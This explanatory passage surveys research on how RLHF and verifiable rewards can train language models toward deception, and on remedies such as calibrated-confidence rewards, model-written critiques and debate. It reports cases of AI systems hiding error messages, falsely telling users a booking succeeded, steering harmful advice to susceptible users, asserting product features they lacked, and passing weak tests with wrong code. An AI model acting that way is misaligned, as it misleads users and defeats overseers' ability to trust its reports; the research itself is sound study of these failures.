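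In a reply published with the critique, the original team said they had used flawed rewards by design. They said they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded deception, and that many real rewards can be gamed. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, as in earlier studies where judges couldn't read the text. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and also cut them short.

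Such a reward imitates a hurried rater poorly, though, because someone with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation. In one of the earlier studies the team cited, the judges couldn't read the text but had other help, such as a tool that marked genuine quotations or a debate between two sides. The critics also objected that the paper doesn't say the reward model wasn't shown the story. A table in its appendix leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the language model's inputs, although that model saw the opening, so a reader could hardly have worked out the set-up from the table.

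The human results are still valid for these particular models. People accepted far more of the models' wrong answers after training, although nobody had trained the models for that purpose. But the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a model can often earn approval by being right. The programming result is stronger evidence because the reward depended on whether the code worked, though only on two easy tests. Together, the experiments suggest that sophistry is most likely when correct answers are hard to produce and the reward does not reliably distinguish them from wrong ones.

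### When raters see only part of what happened

Outside such experiments, raters often lack evidence too. When an assistant searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the rater may see only a short report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. In the paper's model, a rater sees a log of the assistant's work, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief.

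Let J be the average true value of an assistant's work, and J_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. Each piece of work may look better than it is, which is an overestimation, or worse than it is, which is an underestimation. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the average sizes of these two errors, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the behaviour with the highest J_obs, when what we want is the highest J. Lang's team defined two ways in which the result can go wrong, compared with the behaviour that is truly best:

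- **Deceptive inflation:** the assistant's work looks better overall, and raters overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the assistant's work is worse overall, but raters underestimate it less, because the assistant sacrifices real value to make a good impression.

They proved that if no behaviour both looks best and is truly best, RLHF must produce at least one of these failures. Switching from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left-hand side of the equation grows. The right-hand side can grow only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls.

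In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant has installed one piece of software and can either stop or try to install a second. Stopping is worth 1 point. A successful second installation brings the total to 11, and a failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. The assistant can also use a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure brings the total to −5 because the user doesn't know about it.

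A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping early. Suppose a rater who sees that log thinks each explanation equally likely. The log then looks worth halfway between −5 and 1, which is −2. That is better than the −4 for a failure the rater can see. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first installation | 1 | −2 |
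| Tries the second and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is actually best, but RLHF would teach the assistant to hide them, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. RLHF would avoid this here only if the rater, on seeing the short log, thought a hidden failure was at least 83% likely.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop, and the rater thinks a short log hides a failure 90% of the time. Stopping is still worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. An open attempt that will probably fail is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF would therefore teach the assistant to make the attempt, because the rater suspects that an honest decision to stop is a hidden failure.

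The example has the same structure as the robot hand that blocked the camera. The theorem shows that such failures can occur even with careful raters, since Lang's team assumed that raters judge what they see sensibly and apply consistent values. But it doesn't predict how large or frequent the failures will be. Lang's team also assumed that raters don't know how the assistant usually behaves. If raters knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the average true value. A rater who learned that the assistant routinely hides errors would become more suspicious of short logs, though perhaps only after those errors had influenced training.

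Training may work better if it accounts for what raters can see. In four simulated cases, the researchers gave the training procedure an exact description of the rater's beliefs, and it found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth, the example above, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the raters' comparisons don't contain enough information to work out the value of each course of action.

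### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a similar kind of deception in a simulated booking service. The assistant tried to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to respond badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

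The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further with a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, since users rarely compare two answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In other simulations, the assistant encouraged drug use or theft when users wanted support for it, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

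When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this assistant and the original model, so a developer who relied on averages could have missed the problem.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. The team also used GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking simulation, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That tactic also let it avoid reporting the error,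 and the filter was less likely to catch it.

Language models simulated all the users, and Williams's team calls one of the simulations unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on this kind of feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that commercial chatbots can have related problems, though OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of its thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

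Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can only learn tactics that work on raters in general, such as a confident tone or invented statistics. Users reveal much more about themselves in a conversation, and a model can adapt to that. One critic of Wen's experiment also worked on the Williams study, and the critics accept that training on users' approval can encourage deception. They doubt only that Wen's results show much about training on paid raters' judgements.

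### What happens to confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and that its later training, which included RLHF, made its calibration worse.

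The formula for ideal RLHF suggests one reason training can make a model overconfident, even if raters have no taste for confident language. Suppose a model faces questions with two possible answers. It gives its favoured answer to each question 70% of the time, and favoured answers are right 70% of the time, so it is well calibrated. Suppose raters know no more than the model and also prefer the favoured answer 70% of the time. The odds of the model giving that answer start at 7 to 3, and training multiplies them by 7/3 to the power of β, the optimisation strength. The model then gives its favoured answer 84% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% of the time at β = 5, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

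In this example, training also makes the model more accurate. At first, it is right 58% of the time, because it sometimes gives the less likely answer. After the harder training, it almost always gives the more likely answer and is right 70% of the time. But someone who checked the model's probabilities, or asked the question several times to see whether the answers varied, would no longer get a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

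Most users never see those probabilities, only the wording of a single answer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) points out that a well-calibrated model can still mislead people through its wording. Suppose it answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, but states every answer as plain fact. Its confidence is accurate, but readers can't tell from the wording that any answer is uncertain. If raters prefer firm answers, RLHF can remove expressions of doubt even when the model's probabilities still reflect that doubt.

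Training can also make a model too cautious, as it may have done with InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. How RLHF affects wording therefore depends on what raters prefer and what developers ask them to reward.

### Indifference to truth

DeVilling goes further and argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. DeVilling uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only what impression a claim makes, not whether it is true. According to DeVilling, a language model can produce bullshit in this sense without intentions, if its training rewards the impression an answer makes regardless of whether the answer is true.

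The essay offers no new data, and its premise is too strong. Sharma's analysis suggests that raters give truth some weight, and InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. The argument is stronger for questions where raters can't tell a true answer from a false one, because their approval can't reward truth in those cases, however much they value it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's internal belief, p, with what it actually claims, y. The belief is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, and y is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

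$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. A model that always says what it believes scores close to 0. So does one that always says the opposite, since a consistent liar's claims still depend on its beliefs. A score close to 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

In a separate test, the researchers used an imaginary shop where the user could see prices but had to ask an AI assistant about products' features. They controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, such as whether a phone supported 5G. They compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction, and used an AI judge to classify each model's claims.

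| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when it didn't. After RLHF, the difference was 30 points. The assistant's claims depended much less on the facts but still depended on them somewhat, so "indifferent" overstates the change. Liang and colleagues also compared the claims with the model's internal beliefs and concluded that RLHF had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

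This is clearer evidence of false claims than the reading experiment provides, because here the assistant often had the information it needed to answer correctly. But the researchers didn't test whether people found the false claims more convincing. These figures also come from one small model in an artificial shop, and its training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could check what the assistant told them. If customers had rated the assistant after the phone arrived, they would presumably have disapproved of many of those false claims.

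## Rewards that check the answer instead of asking a person

In the imaginary shop, customers rewarded the assistant before they could check its claims. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check comes first, and an answer that fails it gets no reward, however convincing it sounds. But these rewards usually go only to right answers, so a lucky guess gets as much reward as an answer the model knew, and "I don't know" gets none.

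### One sum and one program

Lambert gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20, which makes 77. The model works through the sum and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short script reads only the number in the box and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for any other number.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and gets 77, 78, 75 and 86. In the wrong ones, it counted 1 as a prime, forgot 2, or counted 9. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt with the others. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, traces it to a paper on DeepSeekMath, a maths model. As in the training of ZAYA1-8B, the group's average reward replaces PPO's value function, so an attempt's advantage is

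$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

The four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely. If three attempts had been right, each would have got only +0.58, so a right attempt has more influence when right attempts are rare.

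If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time. With 16 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails falls to 44%. This is one reason developers generate many attempts and choose problems that the model can sometimes solve.

For a program, the check is a set of tests. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The tests check that the function returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A program that passes all three gets a reward of 1, though some developers give partial credit. Many different programs could pass, so the developer doesn't need to store a reference solution.

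A sound check closes both the judgement gap and the modelling gap, because the reward depends neither on raters' approval nor on a model's prediction of it. In the formula for ideal RLHF, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^β, where β is the optimisation strength. At β = 5, a model that starts out right 1% of the time would reach 60%. With raters who prefer the right answer 60% of the time, it would reach only 7%. The exact figures depend on how many points a right answer earns, but the check makes right answers more likely whatever that number is, even on questions that mislead most raters. Developers can also train on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert, whereas they typically train a reward model on its comparisons only once.

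### What a passing answer can hide

Suppose the model is adding the primes below 20 and lists them as 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It leaves out 2 and 7 and includes 9, which isn't prime. But 2 + 7 = 9, so the total is still 77 and the answer earns full reward. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training also reinforces the claim that 9 is prime.

Training on a wide range of problems limits this damage. A model that made the same mistake when asked how many primes there are below 20 would answer seven instead of eight and receive no reward. Bad reasoning is more likely to be rewarded when there are few possible answers, since a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In either case, the reward depends on the final answer, even though the user may be relying on the explanation.

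Tests for programs can be similarly incomplete. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else passes all three Fibonacci tests. A fourth test, for n = 11, would catch it, because the right result is 89. Lambert's own solution is correct but slow, which the tests don't detect. It would call itself about 40 billion times to find the 50th number in the series.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that training hard on a weak check can win more approval for programs without making them much more correct. In a self-published book about small-scale training, Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When models gamed a reward that combined several goals, Verma made the rest of the reward depend on a correct answer. Washbourne and colleagues report that stable training of ZAYA1-8B took substantial work on the checking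 programs.

Persuasive writing can also affect some apparently automatic checks. A maths answer can take many equivalent forms, so several well-known tests use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the stored one. That model may occasionally accept a wrong answer that is written persuasively.

There is no such check for most advice, much of history, or the clause in a user's lease. Lambert contrasts the sum of primes with an explanation of opportunity cost, which somebody has to judge for clarity, accuracy and completeness.

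### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

On most tests of language models, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to guess when they are unsure, just as an exam without negative marking encourages students to fill in every blank. Any answer with a chance of being right has an expected score above zero, which is more than a model gets for abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

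A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an answer is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
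| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 30% confident should therefore guess if there is no penalty, and abstain if a wrong answer loses a point. Giving credit for abstaining works equally well. If "I don't know" scores 0.75 points and a wrong answer scores zero, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% confident, the same threshold as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

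The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, though it made nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the order.

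Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but judging by its grading guide, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

The paper also explains why there are so many facts that models don't know. Pretraining teaches spelling well because the same patterns recur constantly, but a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but right-or-wrong scoring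 gives developers little reason to train it that way.

The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how strongly test scores shape models. Developers don't usually train on the tests, although they choose data and methods partly by the results. OpenAI evidently accepted slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA in return for far fewer errors, so developers can resist the incentive. The argument applies more directly to verifiable rewards, which commonly use the same 1-or-0 scoring during training.

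In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

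Kalai's team proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. The right amount of caution depends on the stakes, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model that knows the rule can guess in a quiz and abstain when wrong answers are heavily penalised. When the researchers stated the rule, the newer small OpenAI model, which had often abstained, became more accurate than o4-mini. Apparently, it had been abstaining on some questions where its best guess was right.

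### Training on abstention and confidence

Developers can build the same penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL deducts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The paper's own method allows finer control over the confidence target, and the researchers report that it largely preserves models' general abilities.

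*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models moderate credit for answering "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

A penalty for wrong answers can backfire if it is introduced too early. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems at first but could reach 80% with practice. With a penalty of one point, it does better by abstaining than by trying. If it learns to abstain every time, all four attempts in a GRPO group score zero and every advantage is zero, so it never gets the practice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse.

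Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid it by having the model always answer and state its confidence, q, as a probability. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The average reward is −0.40 if the model states 100% confidence, 0 if it states 0%, and 0.09, the highest possible, if it states 30%. In general, a model that states its true confidence p gets an average reward of p², so its reward is highest when it also gives the answer most likely to be right.

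Some ways of scoring confidence lack this property. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the model's honest best guess would earn −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They compared the resulting model with one given ordinary right-or-wrong training, measuring calibration error, which is 0 when stated confidence matches accuracy.

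| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary training makes models "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". On HotpotQA, ordinary training reduced the calibration error, but only because accuracy rose. A model with 63% accuracy would get an error of 0.37 by claiming to be certain of every answer, and the results on the other datasets fit the same pattern. Before training, the model's average stated confidence can't have been above about 93%.

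The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, because the model with ordinary training had not been trained to state its confidence. The researchers also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, nearly as low as with the new method, but it required running two large models.

### Whether calibration carries over to other questions

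The model had not trained on any of the six other question sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Its calibration error on them was about half what it had been before training. Damani and colleagues got a similar result when they trained on maths and tested on five other sets, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.25. So the model seems to have learned something about recognising its own uncertainty that wasn't specific to one subject.

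An error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the model could also give high confidence to several conflicting answers, so that its probabilities added up to more than 100%. In the maths experiment, adding fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty reduced the calibration error further, to 0.18, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any training.

Overconfidence can also carry over, as it did with right-or-wrong training. Using AbstentionBench, a 2025 test cited by Damani and colleagues, Polina Kirichenko and others found that training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining when they should. A model that succeeds on problems that always have an answer may learn to assume that all questions do.

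All the question sets in Damani's experiments have known answers, so the results show calibration carrying over from one checkable subject to another. Questions about a lease or a career seldom look like a quiz and may have no agreed answer. A model could learn to express doubt only when a question resembles a test. The assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned a similarly narrow rule, giving harmful advice mainly to the users who rewarded it. A closer test would use realistic requests for advice, none of which appeared in training, whose factual parts experts had settled.

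Another approach trains a model to state its confidence without using an answer key. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) has a model answer the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. The method rewards the model for saying "sure" when an answer is in a large group and "unsure" when it is in a small one. The researchers report that it did better than other methods in most cases, particularly on unfamiliar data. In principle, developers could apply such a reward to questions nobody can check. But like the reward based on the Bayesian truth serum, it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

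Forecasts could be checked against what happens, though only later. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, it loses 0.09 points under the Brier term if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The same rule would work for elections or company profits, and no rater's opinion would affect the score. Developers could also use past events that happened after the model's training text ended. They would need many questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right forecast. Advice is harder to score this way, because a person who asks whether to leave a job sees the result of only one choice.

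## Giving raters help with answers they cannot judge alone

When a script can't check whether an answer, such as a chatbot's explanation of a tenant's lease, is correct, developers can try to make raters more accurate, usually with help from another language model. Researchers call this scalable oversight because the help should improve as models do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgment as quickly becoming the weakest part of training, partly because people make mistakes under time pressure and the model then learns those mistakes.

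Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a 40-page lease and asks for an explanation. The 1,500-word answer has one error. It gives the notice period as one month, but a schedule at the back of the lease requires two. A rater with three minutes to check the answer finds it clear and thorough, and approves it.

A model could write a critique of the answer, two models could argue about it in front of the rater, or an AI judge could grade it against written criteria. Any of these might make raters' verdicts more alike, but the verdicts will track truth better only if the help shows the two-month clause to whoever is judging.

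### Critiques written by a model

A good critique of the lease answer would point out that the answer gives the notice period as one month, while paragraph 4 of the schedule sets it at two. The rater can check paragraph 4 in under a minute, without reading the other 39 pages. The critique adds information about the facts because it directs the rater to the relevant paragraph.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles. The researchers trained models on critiques that people had written, then asked raters to list the faults in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden. Raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without, so even with help they missed it more often than not. The writers judged about the same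 share of the raters' criticisms valid in both cases (71% and 73%), which suggests the helped raters weren't simply accepting more bad criticisms.

RLHF usually needs raters to choose between two answers, not to list faults. Saunders and colleagues had tried this comparison task first, treating the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single rater more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise. The standard was also a poor one, because it would have counted against a critique that exposed an error all five raters had missed.

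*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. The researchers used RLHF, which could have taught it to write critiques that only sounded right. To prevent this, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one, then had the same programmers rank critiques of that code. Because the programmers knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

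CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes over each piece of code. It also reported more trivial or non-existent bugs than they did. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms.

False alarms can cancel the benefit of a critic if raters believe everything it says. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a hidden error. A rater working alone catches 5 of these and wrongly rejects no good answers, so 85 verdicts are right. A critic flags 12 of the 20 bad answers, but also 16 of the 80 good ones. A rater who rejects exactly the answers the critic flags gets only 76 verdicts right.

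| How the rater works | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 85 |
| Believes every critique | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 76 |
| Checks every critique correctly | 12 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 92 |

With these invented numbers, the same critic makes a trusting rater worse and a careful one better.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer again with the critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted critiques that described problems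 that didn't exist.

Neither team trained a chatbot on judgements made with help, so neither showed whether such help produces a better one. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases that might make RLHF worse.

### The argument for debate

A critique gives the rater only one side of the argument, whereas debate lets the other side reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models state answers to a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each model is trained only to win. Once trained, it can answer questions without an opponent, because the purpose of the debate is to shape its answers during training.

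In the lease example, one model gives the notice period as one month and the other gives it as two. The first quotes a sentence that does mention one month. The second cites the heading above that sentence, "Parking space", so the judge now has to check only the heading.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A model defending the wrong notice period has to explain away the schedule, and each new false statement gives its opponent something else to attack. If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, so training will favour it.

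Debate could also, in principle, settle questions whose answers take far too many steps for the judge to check. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with 1,000 steps, and the two models disagree about the result. The judge asks each model for its value at step 500. If the values match, the dispute is about the second half of the calculation, and otherwise it starts in the first half. Halving the remaining steps in this way about ten times leaves a single step, which the judge can check. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2018 proposal came with a proof that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

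Real debaters don't play perfectly. The original argument assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponentially long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which the honest side needs far less computation, even against an opponent with exponential resources. Debate can also fail through obfuscated arguments, in which one side gives a long, plausible argument with a flaw that the other side can't locate. The wrong side then wins if the judge treats an unrefuted argument as proven.

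### Experiments with debate

Whether debate helps seems to depend on what the judge can see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges who answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. In both, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan's team also found that judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, which gives some support to the idea that truth has an advantage.

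But a judge who can't read the story can learn a lot from any genuine quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and others tested weak AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden from them. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from giving judges evidence, rather than from making them better at weighing it. A rater who has the lease but no time to read it is somewhere between these two kinds of judge.

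Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. In three of the five model pairings they tried, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two.

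In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critic had spoken, taking its opinion on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the later rounds of argument didn't change the judges' accuracy, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, which also costs less to run.

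In some studies, debate has helped people who start out with mistaken beliefs judge claims more accurately. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

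The gain looks less impressive because people in the debate group started almost nine points below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so answering again at random would have raised their accuracy by that much. When AI models judged in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

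In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical tactic, such as extra length, jargon or faulty logic. The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments might have less effect. Speaking order, which they hadn't designed as a tactic, had a larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

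### Training against a critic

These experiments tested judges, but debate is meant to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on maths problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. The same model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role, criticised it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If it accepted the solution in six of them, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

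Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, another case of over-optimisation. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), while training on the known answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when to stop training.

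The critic helped only because the researchers limited how much it could write. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, even against correct solutions, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, models trained on debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which training improved accuracy but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

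### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can write down what a good answer looks like and have an AI judge apply that description, instead of helping a rater with each answer. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices, as they would on raters' choices.

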